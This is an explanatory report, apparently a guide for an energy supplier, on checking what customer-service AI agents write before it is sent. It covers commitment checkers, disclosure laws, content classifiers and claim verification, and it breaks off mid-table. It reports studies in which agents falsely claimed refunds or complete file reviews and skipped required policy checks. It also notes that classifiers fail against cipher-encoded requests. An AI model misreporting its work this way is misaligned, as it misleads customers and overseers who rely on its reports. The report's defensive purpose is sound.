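Two people labelled 300 of the replies without seeing the checker's verdicts, and agreed almost perfectly on the 100 that both labelled. By their labels, the checker caught 92% of the failures, and 69% of the replies it flagged were real failures. Most of its false alarms were replies that the labellers read as an honest refusal or a clarifying question. Even if every such disagreement counts against the checker, at least 31.5% of the small models' replies failed when the models had no tools.

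The 69% comes from a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with promises, and precision can be far lower in real traffic. Tang and colleagues also sampled about 49,000 replies that chatbots without tools wrote in 2023 and 2024. They ran the checker on the 6,569 with promise-like wording and on 1,994 of the others, and estimated that it would flag 0.17% of all such replies. People confirmed 7 of 49 flagged empty promises, a precision of 14%. Most of the false alarms were promises inside text that the user had asked for, such as a character's line in a story. The supplier's emails won't contain stories, but most of them may contain no faulty promise, so the supplier should measure precision on its own messages before relying on the 69%.

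### False reports of finished work

Falsely telling a customer "We have issued your refund" is more serious than making a vague promise because the customer has no reason to follow it up. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured such claims in 9,876 simulated airline, retail and telecom customer-service conversations, using agents from eight model families. The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks, and in 616 of those failures the closing message still claimed success. One airline agent reported a $686 refund that the database had no record of.

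The 616 messages account for 36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations. The share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to conclude, without checking, that the action must have worked. Some of these messages may have been partly true, since an agent can correctly report one action and still fail the task because of another.

In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures came with a false report. The simulated customer in these tasks could also check and change the state of the service, which may have exposed mistakes before the conversation ended. Advani can't rule out other explanations, because only one domain gave the customer this ability.

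#### Judges that trust a confident ending

Advani then asked five language models to spot the false reports. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5. None of the models scored above 0.65, even with a full description of the task's requirements. They tended to treat confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. All five language models are old by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

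Advani also reports that when each method flagged a tenth of the conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false reports and the best judge only 13%. That comparison is misleading. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test conversations contained false reports, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its conversations would have found only about a fifth of the false reports. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false reports are, and the classifier scores higher on that too.

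The classifier learns the vocabulary of one business and does worse on another. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7. In addition, half of the conversations it flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms.

The supplier needs neither method for a refund. Its program can look for a refund call in the conversation, confirm that the payment system accepted it, and check that the charge and amount match the email. An accepted refund supports "we have issued your refund", but not "the money is in your account". Alternatively, the program could insert the sentence itself after the payment system confirms the refund, instead of leaving it to the agent.

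#### Claims to have checked everything

An agent's claim to have read or checked something is harder to verify because reading and checking leave no entry in a ledger. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted within the models' context windows. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it, yet the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

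Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with the agent claiming it had reviewed everything, and another 27.5% didn't mention that the review was incomplete. In total, 80.4% were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

The researchers made these tasks long and demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't carry over to a short refund conversation. Severe cases are also much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

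Smyth and colleagues compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened, and that method carries over better than their rates do. If the supplier's agent writes "I've checked all your bills from the past year and found no other errors", a program can list the bills that the billing tool returned and check whether any are missing. The program can catch a claim about bills that the agent never loaded, but it can't tell whether the agent compared the bills properly.

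### Whether the agent was authorised

The checker from *Empty Commitments* tests whether an agent can do something, not whether the company allows it. It would probably have passed the Air Canada chatbot's reply, which told the customer how to apply for a refund and promised no later action by the chatbot. Similarly, "Send us your old bills and we'll refund those too" needs no tool call under the study's rules, because the agent will run again when the customer writes. The refund tool's £500 cap can't block the offer either, because the customer reads it before any refund call takes place.

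Completing a task successfully doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. Advani cites a study of customer-service tasks by Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in which 27% to 78% of officially successful completions involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. These figures cover how agents carried out tasks, not what they offered customers, so they are only indirect evidence about unauthorised promises.

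#### A table of permitted offers

The simplest control is a list of what the agent may offer. The supplier's could look like this:

| Offer | Limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of a double charge | £500 | The billing system shows both payments |
| Goodwill credit | £25 | None in the past 12 months |
| Callback from staff | Next working day at the earliest | The agent has created a ticket |
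| Payment plan | Not allowed | Staff only |

A model extracts each offer from the agent's email as a short record with a type, an amount and a date. A program compares the record with the table of permitted offers and blocks any offer that is missing from the table or over a limit. A promise to phone the customer tomorrow fails this check if tomorrow is a Sunday, even if the agent has created a ticket.

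The program can compare a promise with the table of limits exactly, but the model that extracts promises from replies can miss some. In *Empty Commitments*, the detector found a promise in only 69% of the replies where people found one. Many of the missed promises were probably harmless, since the whole checker still caught 92% of failures. But a table of limits must also cover feasible promises, and it can't stop an offer that the model misses. The supplier can reduce this risk by having the agent choose offers from the table and having the program write the sentences that contain amounts and dates.

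#### Comparison with the written policy

"Double charges are refundable for 12 months" isn't an offer to one customer, so it may not match any row. A claim checker can compare it with the supplier's refund policy instead. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply, but the page it linked to excluded them. A check that compared the two texts could have caught the contradiction.

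#### Policies as logical rules

A company can also translate its policy into formal rules and let a program called a solver test statements against them. Suppose the supplier's policy is

refundable(*c*) ⇔ double(*c*) and age(*c*) ≤ 6,

where *c* is a charge and its age is in months. The email's sentence becomes

double(*c*) and age(*c*) ≤ 12 ⇒ refundable(*c*).

The solver searches for a charge that fits the policy but breaks the email's rule. A double charge from nine months ago is one example, because it is refundable under the email's rule but not under the policy. The program can reject the email's sentence and give this charge as the reason. If no such charge is possible, the sentence follows from the policy.

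The solver has an advantage over a language model's judgement because it checks every combination of conditions, including ones nobody thought to test, which matters most for policies with many exceptions. But the reliability of its answer depends on how accurately the policy is translated. Someone has to decide whether the six months run from the payment or the bill, and a phrase such as "in exceptional circumstances" may have no exact translation.

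Staff can review and correct the policy's translation once, but a model has to translate each new email and may drop a condition or misread a sentence. The solver would then correctly check a statement that the email didn't make. *VERITYGATE* had a similar weakness, since its exact tests passed an unsupported claim after the model left the declaration fields empty. To measure these errors, the supplier can write sentences its staff know to be right or wrong under the policy and run them through both the translation and the solver.

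## Prohibited content and required disclosures

The supplier's email also fails to tell the customer that an AI wrote it. The earlier checks can't catch this because they look for problems in the text that is there, not for missing text. An empty email would pass a check for prohibited content but fail a check for required disclosures. Cutting a sentence to remove prohibited content can also remove a notice that the law requires, so the supplier should check disclosures last, on the exact text it is about to send.

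### Word lists

The simplest test for prohibited content is a list of forbidden words. Suppose the supplier doesn't want its agent to compare its prices with a competitor's. A list of competitors' names would flag "We have received your final meter reading from Northgrid", a routine message to a customer who is switching. It would miss "You won't find a cheaper tariff anywhere".

*DynaGuard* (2025) contains a similar case. A company's policy forbids its agent to mention tax havens and shell companies, and the agent recommends "Cayman Shells Ltd.", a shop that sells seashells. The reply follows the policy, but a list containing "Cayman" and "shell" would flag it. Word lists work best for strings that are wrong in any context, such as slurs or the name of a tariff the supplier has withdrawn.

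### Classifiers with fixed categories

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a list, so it can recognise a threat that contains no threatening word. Most classifiers come with fixed categories. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has eight categories for replies: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive falsehoods and copyright violations. None covers comparisons with a competitor or is designed to catch careless medical or financial advice.

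Even within a category, people disagree about what counts as harmful. To find the disputed cases, the Qwen team trained one version of the classifier on extra safe examples and another on extra unsafe ones, then labelled items "controversial" when the two versions disagreed. The finished classifier treats controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

The mode can affect results more than the model does. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. On user requests in Aegis, a public test set, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On requests in OpenAI's public test set, it scored 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The two sets use different standards for what counts as unsafe. On replies, the two modes' scores are usually within a few points of each other.

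### Models that read a written policy

A newer kind of classifier takes the policy as part of its input. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model that receives an instruction about context and strictness, a yes-or-no question, and the text to judge. The supplier could use the question "Does this email compare our prices with another supplier's?" and change it whenever its policy changes, without retraining the model. Other models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a whole policy and generate written reasoning before a verdict, which is slower and costs more.

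### From a score to a decision

Shieldstral's answer is a number. The software reads the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no", *y* and *n*, and converts them into a probability:

score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*).

If *y* is 1.2 and *n* is 2.6, the score is 0.20. The program then compares the score with a threshold. It sends this email if the threshold is 0.5 and holds it if the threshold is 0.15.

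To choose the threshold, the supplier needs a sample of its own emails that people have labelled as sound or faulty. If it can accept false alarms on 5% of sound emails, it picks the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of the sound emails in the sample, then counts how many of the faulty ones score above it.

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues compared eight models this way in *Iris Content Guard* (2026). Their own classifier, made by the AI company Reflection, gives each message 14 scores, one per category of harm, and flags the message if the highest score reaches the threshold. The table shows how the ranking changes under the 5% limit.

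| Model and text | F1 with default settings | Harmful items caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard, requests | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, requests | 88.5% | 46.6% |
| Iris Content Guard, replies | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, replies | 81.3% | 48.3% |

DeepSeek almost ties with Iris on F1 but catches far fewer harmful requests when false alarms are limited. This is because models that reason first tend to end up almost certain, so their scores cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose such a model gives a score of 0.99 or more to 85% of harmful messages and 8% of safe ones. Every threshold up to 0.99 flags too many safe messages, and a higher threshold has to separate harmful and safe messages that have nearly the same score.

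It is usually better to set different thresholds for different kinds of content. Ovalle and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each harm, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system that accepts new categories and a new threshold with every request. The supplier might hold an email that scores 0.2 for dangerous electrical advice, but hold one that remarks on a competitor only if it scores 0.8.

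### Finished messages and streaming text

A chatbot usually displays its reply as the model writes it, so a customer may read a harmful sentence before the reply is complete. One remedy is to run an ordinary classifier on the text so far. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) names two tools that do this, treating the unfinished reply as complete. But a sentence's meaning can depend on what follows. For example, "Some people plug a generator into a wall socket during a power cut" looks like a dangerous tip if the classifier hasn't yet seen the next sentence, "Never do this."

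Repeated checks are also slow. If the classifier rereads the reply from the start after every 32 new tokens, a 320-token reply takes ten passes, and the classifier processes 55 chunks of that size instead of ten.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by judging each new token without rereading the earlier ones. It flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, so that one stray verdict doesn't stop a harmless reply. To train it, the Qwen team had to find the point at which each harmful reply turned harmful:

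1. They cut the reply after each token and had several models continue it from there.
2. They looked for points from which at least 85% of the continuations were harmful.
3. A separate model judged whether the text up to that point was already harmful, without guessing what would follow.
4. The first token that met both conditions marked the start of the harmful part.

Streaming lowered the largest model's average F1 on English replies from 83.9% for finished text to 81.1%. In 813 replies, people had marked the first unsafe sentence. The streaming model's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time, though the customer could already have read the start of it.

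*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a model that intervenes earlier by estimating how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are. The paper reports that the model intervened in a more timely way and missed fewer harmful replies than a comparable streaming method. However, the model can stop a reply because it predicted harmful text that the agent would never have written.

The supplier doesn't need a streaming check for email, because nobody reads an email before the program sends it. In a live chat, the program could hold back each sentence until a classifier has checked it. Checking sentence by sentence doesn't help with a missing disclosure, since the notice might still appear in the last line. Putting the notice at the start removes that problem.

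### Measured error rates

Most published figures come from the models' developers. Shieldstral was Iris Content Guard's closest rival on replies at the 5% limit, catching 65.7% of the harmful ones. But the benchmark was Reflection's own and followed its safety policy. Iris was trained on that policy, while the other models were at most given it in a prompt. Shieldstral did better in Mistral's own tests, with an average F1 of 84.9% on text, according to Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation*.

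*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers built by others. On finished replies, the best, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. Meta's well-known Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of only 63%, mainly because it missed many harmful replies. When attackers disguised their requests in a cipher or another encoding, YuFeng's F1 on the replies fell from 86% to 35%. Three language models voted on the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

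Other results vary just as widely. *ExpGuard* (2026) presents a classifier for specialised domains that missed an average of 21.9% of harmful replies across five public test sets, compared with 43.3% for Llama Guard 3. Its miss rate on individual sets ranged from 8.4% to 44.2%. These were general safety tests, so they don't show how well the classifier recognises bad advice in a specialised field. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about an AI chip, also introduces classifiers. Its larger model flagged 9.8% of harmless items, compared with 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models.

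Because of the base-rate problem, error rates like these would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If one of the supplier's 1,000 emails is harmful, YuFeng's error rates would produce about 147 false alarms, and even the 5% limit would produce about 50. The real number would probably be lower, because test sets contain many difficult cases. In *TRACE*, for example, 57% of the requests were unsafe but only 45% of the replies were, so many of the safe replies answered dangerous questions, which makes them much harder to judge than an email about a double charge.

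Only the supplier's own data can settle this. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents in production, warns that the share of messages a filter blocks is not an error rate, and that measuring errors requires examples with known labels. To measure the detection rate, the supplier would have to write some of the faulty emails itself, since a sample of ordinary emails may not contain any faulty ones.

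### An organisation's own rules

The figures above are for harms that most companies would want to block. A company's own rules are harder to apply, as *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed with 1,000 invented conversations in ten areas, including fraud, defamation and specialised advice. Each conversation came with three written policies. The first had about 16 rules, the second added exceptions and conditions for a total of about 29, and the third had about 33 rules written in invented terms. A model scored a point only if it named every broken rule and no others.

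The researchers also tested some models on one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy laid out for them. The table shows the share of conversations that two models got exactly right.

| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
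| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scoring makes the models look worse than they are. If errors on different rules were independent, a model that judged 96% of the rules correctly would get all 16 right in only about half of the conversations. With 29 rules, it would get them all right in around a third, so GPT-5.5's drop in the second column may be due more to the number of rules than to the exceptions. Newer models may also do better. But the average conversation broke five or six rules, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on clean messages.

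The smaller model did much better when it was given one rule at a time, which suggests that the supplier should ask a separate question for each rule. This would also produce more false alarms, because each question can wrongly flag an email. If 29 independent questions each had a false positive rate of 1%, together they would flag about a quarter of sound emails.

Like word lists, models can flag claims that the chatbot mentions but doesn't make. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had denied, or attributed to someone else, as the chatbot's own view. A classifier with this fault might flag "We can't comment on whether Northgrid is cheaper" as a comparison with a competitor, so the supplier's test set should include sentences like it.

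Some company rules require text instead of forbidding it. One rule in the benchmark requires the chatbot to make clear that any guidance it gives is general information and not legal advice. A classifier can detect such guidance in the email, and a program can then add the disclaimer if it is missing.

### How to add a disclosure and check it

The procedure has four steps:

1. Classify the message by channel, recipient, place and subject. The program already knows the channel, and the account record gives the recipient and the address. The subject often follows from the agent's tool calls, such as a refund, and a model needs to read the message only when it doesn't.
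2. Look up the duties that apply in a table that the legal staff maintain. The table should spell out the exceptions, because models handle those poorly when they have to work them out from a long policy.
3. Insert the approved wording from a template.
4. Confirm that the notice is present, that the customer can read it, and that nothing else in the message contradicts it.

For a refund email, the template might be:

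> An AI system wrote this message. To reach a member of staff, reply STAFF.

A program can check for a required notice with a simple string comparison, as long as it checks the finished message. Earlier checks are not enough because an email system may truncate a long message, and an agent that rewrites a flagged email may drop the notice.

How to make a required notice clear depends on the channel. In an email, the program can check that the notice isn't in tiny or pale type or behind a link. The notice should be in the same language as the rest of the message. On a phone call, a person or a machine has to say it aloud.

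Contradictions are the hardest part to detect because the program has to interpret the email. If the email ends "Best wishes, Sarah, your personal account manager", the customer may reasonably believe that a person wrote it, even if the notice says otherwise. A list of forbidden sign-offs will catch some cases. For the rest, the program can use a model to check whether the email gives the impression that a person wrote it. The program should remove the notice first, because the notice may cause the model to miss the contradiction.

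### Why a template is safer than an instruction

The supplier could instead tell the agent to say in every email that it is an AI. The agent would then generate the notice token by token, like the rest of the email, so it might omit or alter the notice. The chance of this depends on the other text, including what the customer wrote, so a customer who asks the agent to skip the robot disclaimer may well succeed. Such a request wouldn't affect a program that adds a stored sentence, because the program doesn't use the customer's message.

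A template is also easier to test. Testing one email for each row of the table shows whether the program inserts the right notice. A model's rare omissions are much harder to find. If the agent omits the notice from one email in 1,000, a test of 300 emails has a 74% chance of finding no omissions.

In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots break company rules that are in their instructions. They invented 30 companies and wrote 900 customer requests, nearly all of which involved two or three rules at once. The five models tested failed 2.4% to 4.2% of the time when they had to follow just one of the rules, and 15.9% to 49.3% when they had to follow all the relevant rules in one reply.

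The failure rate seems to increase because the rules interfere with one another. If three rules each failed independently 4.2% of the time, the combined failure rate would be about 12%, which is lower than the best model's. The supplier's agent already has to apologise, report the refund and state the policy correctly in one email, and a notice would add a fourth task. The evidence is indirect, because the study covered company rules in general and a language model judged the replies.

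Templates can fail too. If the table has no row for a location, every email to customers there will lack the notice, whereas a model that sometimes omits the notice would still include it in most emails. But the table's error is the same in every one of those emails, so one test or complaint is enough to find it, and one correction fixes it.

### Disclosure duties now in law

The table summarises four duties. The last two columns matter most for the program because they specify when a duty applies and what satisfies it.

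| Duty | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50, since 2 August 2026 | People interact with an AI system | Making clear that it is an AI |
| California AB 1609, from 1 January 2027 | A large business's chatbot could pass for a person | A clear notice in the same medium |
| California's companion-chatbot law, already in force | A user expresses suicidal thoughts, or is a known minor | Referral to a crisis service, or regular reminders |
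| California AB 1609, from 1 January 2027 | A customer asks for a person | A connection within 15 minutes or an appointment |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 50 requires companies that provide or use AI systems to make it clear when people are interacting with AI, as Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026) explains. The requirement doesn't apply where this is obvious from the context. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives a customer service chatbot as an example of a system the rule covers. If the supplier also served customers in Ireland, its agent would need a notice telling them they are interacting with AI.

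The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but largely left Article 50 alone. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), the amendment deferred only specific obligations, and most of the article already applies. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that the substance of the transparency duties didn't change.

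The exception is Article 50(2), which requires systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output in a form that software can detect. A sentence at the top of an email would not satisfy this duty, because the mark has to be machine-readable. Before the amendment was adopted, the law firm Sidley described a delay for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, and SAIG gave 2 December 2026 as the end of that delay.

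#### California's rules on bots

California already prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A new law, available in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), goes further for customer service and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual U.S. revenue. It exempts certain telecom and water services that state utility rules already cover, but has no similar exemption for electricity.

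The law prohibits a business from representing its chatbot as a human. It also requires the business to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The notice has to appear in the medium the chatbot is using, so a line on the supplier's website probably wouldn't cover the chatbot's emails.

The law also defines a customer as a California resident, with residence determined by the account address. The program can therefore use the address in the account record instead of guessing the customer's location from a phone number or internet connection.

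#### A rule for conversations about suicide

Some duties depend on what the user says. According to Mayer Brown (2025), California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

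The supplier's refund agent isn't a companion chatbot, but its table may also need to handle requirements triggered by the customer's message or by elapsed time, as this rule does. The referral depends on the customer's message, so a program that classifies only the agent's reply could miss it. A customer who can't pay a bill may write something that calls for a hotline number, whether or not the law requires one. The three-hour reminder depends on the time since the last one, so the program has to track time throughout the conversation.

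### A duty that wording can't meet

AB 1609 also requires businesses to let customers ask for a member of staff with an ordinary command or request during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. After the connection, it must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

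A template can tell the customer how to ask for a person, but it can't ensure that one is available. "A colleague will be with you within 15 minutes" would pass every test for presence and legibility, but if no one is available, it is one of the empty promises described earlier. To check that this duty is met, the program has to recognise the request, confirm that the agent created a ticket or an appointment, and measure how long the customer waits.

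The 15-minute target doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, so the supplier's emails and live chat would need separate rows in the table. A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000, and only public prosecutors can bring a case.

Another California law, on food delivery, sets a condition that is harder to detect. Customer Experience Dive reports that delivery platforms may keep using automated systems for complaints, but must let customers promptly reach a person if automation can't resolve the issue. This duty applies whether or not the customer asks for a person, so a platform has to recognise when its agent has failed, even if the agent has told the customer that the issue is resolved.

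## How a claim is checked against retrieved evidence

The supplier's email also tells the customer that "Double charges are refundable for 12 months". Suppose the supplier's policy for household customers reads, "You must claim back a duplicate payment within six months of making it." A separate policy allows business customers 12 months. A claim checker takes a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict. Here it should find the household policy and reject the claim. This takes six steps.

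| Step | Result for the email |
|---|---|
| Select checkable sentences | Keep the sentences about the refund and the 12 months. Send the promised phone call to the check for commitments |
| Split them into single claims | The sentence about 12 months already makes only one claim |
| Restore missing context | "Household customers of this supplier can claim back a double charge for 12 months after paying it" |
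| Retrieve evidence | The household refund policy |
| Return a verdict | Contradicted, because the limit is six months |
| Combine the verdicts | The email fails |

Many checkers of this kind descend from FActScore, a 2023 method that split model-written biographies into single facts and judged each one supported or not supported by Wikipedia. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) describes some later changes. SAFE (2024) searched Google instead of Wikipedia, while VeriScore (2024) checked only verifiable claims and added a third verdict. Claimify, a 2025 method from Microsoft researchers, focused on extracting the claims correctly.

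### Turning the email into claims

If the checker selects too many sentences, it wastes effort on some that no evidence could settle, such as "We hope this helps". *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research agents, therefore uses an extraction prompt that leaves out opinions, forecasts, recommendations and disclaimers. Selecting too few sentences is more dangerous. The apology "We are sorry about the double charge" also states that the supplier charged twice, and a checker that skips apologies will never test that claim. Saeed and Razniewski extract at most ten claims from each article, which is enough to estimate a model's accuracy, but a check that decides whether to send an email has to cover every claim.

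The checker then splits each sentence wherever one part could be right and another wrong. The main risk is losing a qualifier. If the split shortens the supplier's sentence to "Double charges are refundable", the policy supports the shortened claim, so the wrong time limit reaches the customer. The prompt in *AgenticFinBench* requires every claim to keep its material qualifiers and every claim about a number to also keep any unit and time period in the original.

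Splitting a passage into too few claims can hide which part is doubtful, as an example in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos from company filings, and a program checked 77,272 claims against the same filings. In a memo on Home Depot, the program treated five figures as one claim, matched three of them, and called the claim partially verified. Four of the five figures also appeared in separate claims elsewhere in the memo, and the program verified all four. The doubtful figure was the number of customer transactions, but the combined verdict didn't identify it. Such mistakes were uncommon. People who reviewed 500 extracted claims found the boundaries right in 96% of them and the meaning intact in all of them, although the memos followed a fixed format that probably made extraction easier.

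A claim often makes no sense out of context, so SAFE added a step that rewrites each claim with the names and details it needs from the surrounding text. The rewriting can introduce errors. If the model assumes that the supplier's customer is a business, the 12-month claim becomes true. Claimify handles this risk by extracting nothing from a sentence when the context doesn't make clear which meaning the writer intended. This makes sense for a research tool, but in the supplier's system an omitted sentence would go out unchecked. The program should instead return the ambiguous sentence to the agent and ask for a clearer one.

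Restoring context can also recover a missing source. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long research reports, gives the example of a sentence that cites a source for the efficiency of solar cells, followed by one that explains "this dramatic increase" and cites nothing. The checker uses a model to identify which earlier sentences each sentence depends on, then adds their sources to any the sentence already cites. A wrong link does limited harm because the claim passes only if the added source supports it. The checker skips claims that have no source of their own and none from earlier sentences, such as a claim that the panels can withstand a hurricane.

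### Finding the right passage

The wording of a search can favour the claim being checked. A search for "double charge refund 12 months" will probably rank the business policy first because it contains "12 months", and that policy appears to support the email. Saeed and Razniewski avoid this by searching only for the subject of the article, so the claim's wording can't influence which pages come back. However, a search this broad may miss the one paragraph that settles the claim. The supplier could instead search for the topic and type of customer, without the number.

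The checker also has to confirm that a passage is about the same thing as the claim. Luo and colleagues compare the company, reporting period, definition of the measure, accounting basis, scope, units and version of the source before using a passage. If any of these differ, the passage doesn't count as a contradiction. These rules sometimes fail, and in one case the checker compared a quarterly figure with evidence for the full year. For a refund policy, the equivalent details are the type of customer, the type of charge and the dates when the policy applied.

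The short extract under a search result can also mislead, because it may leave out a heading such as "Business customers". The auditing model in *AgenticFinBench* may use these extracts only as leads and must open the page before giving a verdict.

### Missing evidence and contradiction

Saeed and Razniewski give their checking model a strict rule for choosing between the three verdicts. A claim is supported if the evidence states it or directly implies it. It is contradicted ("refuted" in their prompt) only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with it. In every other case the evidence is insufficient, including when it doesn't mention the subject.

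One of their examples is the claim that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that the school was founded in 1850 contradicts the claim, while evidence that it is in Paris and teaches art is insufficient. Similarly, a help page that explains how to report a double charge but gives no time limit can't contradict the 12 months in the supplier's email. A page that said "We refund duplicate payments automatically for six months" wouldn't contradict the email either, because a customer might still be able to ask for a refund in month nine.

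Giving claims with insufficient evidence their own verdict has a large effect on the results. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and checked a random sample against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia had an article on the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and had too little information to judge 30.5%. If the check had counted insufficient evidence as contradiction, nearly a third of the claims would have looked wrong.

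Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the problem is mostly a lack of evidence rather than false claims. On the most obscure subjects, the share of claims with insufficient evidence rose to 43%, while the share contradicted stayed below 2%. This is consistent with their view but doesn't prove it, because models may also invent more about obscure subjects, and a detail's absence from an article doesn't show whether the model invented it.

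Even with the rule in the prompt, the checking model sometimes marked a claim "contradicted" when the evidence simply didn't mention it. The researchers' program therefore searches the model's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes those verdicts to "insufficient". This changed 2.3% of the initial "contradicted" verdicts. A human reviewer still disagreed with "contradicted" more often than with the other two verdicts.

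#### When a gap does count as evidence

The rule suits articles and policies, which nobody expects to mention everything, but not complete registers. If every refund creates an entry in the supplier's ledger and the ledger has none for this customer, "We have issued your refund" is false. Before drawing that conclusion, the program needs confirmation that the register is complete and that the search covered all of it.

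Some claims are about missing information. Codex, one of the agents that Luo and colleagues tested, wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when the filings contained it. One memo reported Home Depot's comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release gave it as 0.8%. A single passage can disprove such a claim, but confirming it requires searching every document. If the supplier's agent writes "Our terms set no time limit", the checker should not accept a failed search as support.

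If no evidence exists, a checker can look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the text, such as a different answer when it is asked again. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* that these signals and evidence-based checks caught different errors, and that combining them worked better than either alone. This may help with general knowledge. But for a refund policy, the supplier can look up the limit, and a model may be confident even if it learned another company's rule.

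### Combining the verdicts

FActScore measures the share of facts that the evidence supports. This average is useful for comparing models but is a poor basis for deciding whether to send an email. An email with three supported claims and one contradicted claim scores 75%, and the contradicted claim may be a promise that costs the supplier money. The average also depends on how it treats insufficient verdicts. In Saeed and Razniewski's sample, GPT-5-mini scored 97.1% excluding those verdicts and 68.4% including them.

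For a decision about sending, one contradicted claim should be enough to fail the message. Messages then fail far more often than individual claims. Luo and colleagues found that the filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, but between 36.94% and 41.11% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of *n* claims is contradicted independently with probability *p*, the chance that a message contains at least one is

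1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

DeepSeek's memos had about 48 claims each, and 1.17% of its claims were contradicted. The formula therefore gives 43% as the share of memos with at least one contradicted claim, and the actual share was 40%. For Codex, with 63 claims per memo and a rate of 1.77%, the formula gives 68%, but the actual share was only 37% because its errors were concentrated in fewer memos, with an average of three in each affected one. The supplier's emails are much shorter, with four claims each, so at a rate of 1.5%, about 6% of them would contain a contradicted claim.

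Combining verdicts can also hide an omission. If the agent correctly writes that double charges are refundable for six months but leaves out that this customer's six months ended last week, every claim passes and the email is still misleading. Saeed and Razniewski note that their method doesn't measure completeness or omission. The supplier would need a separate rule, such as requiring any email that mentions the limit to also give the customer's own deadline.

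### Support and truth

A verdict of "supported" means that the claim agrees with the evidence, which may itself be wrong. *AgenticFinBench* checks each claim separately for provenance and correctness. A claim passes the provenance check if the agent's own record of tool results supports it. The agent's reasoning doesn't count as support, and a calculation counts only if its inputs are in the record. The correctness check compares the claim with reliable evidence, including outside sources if the record isn't enough. The table shows the four possible outcomes with an example of each.

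| Outcome | In the agent's record | Correctness check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
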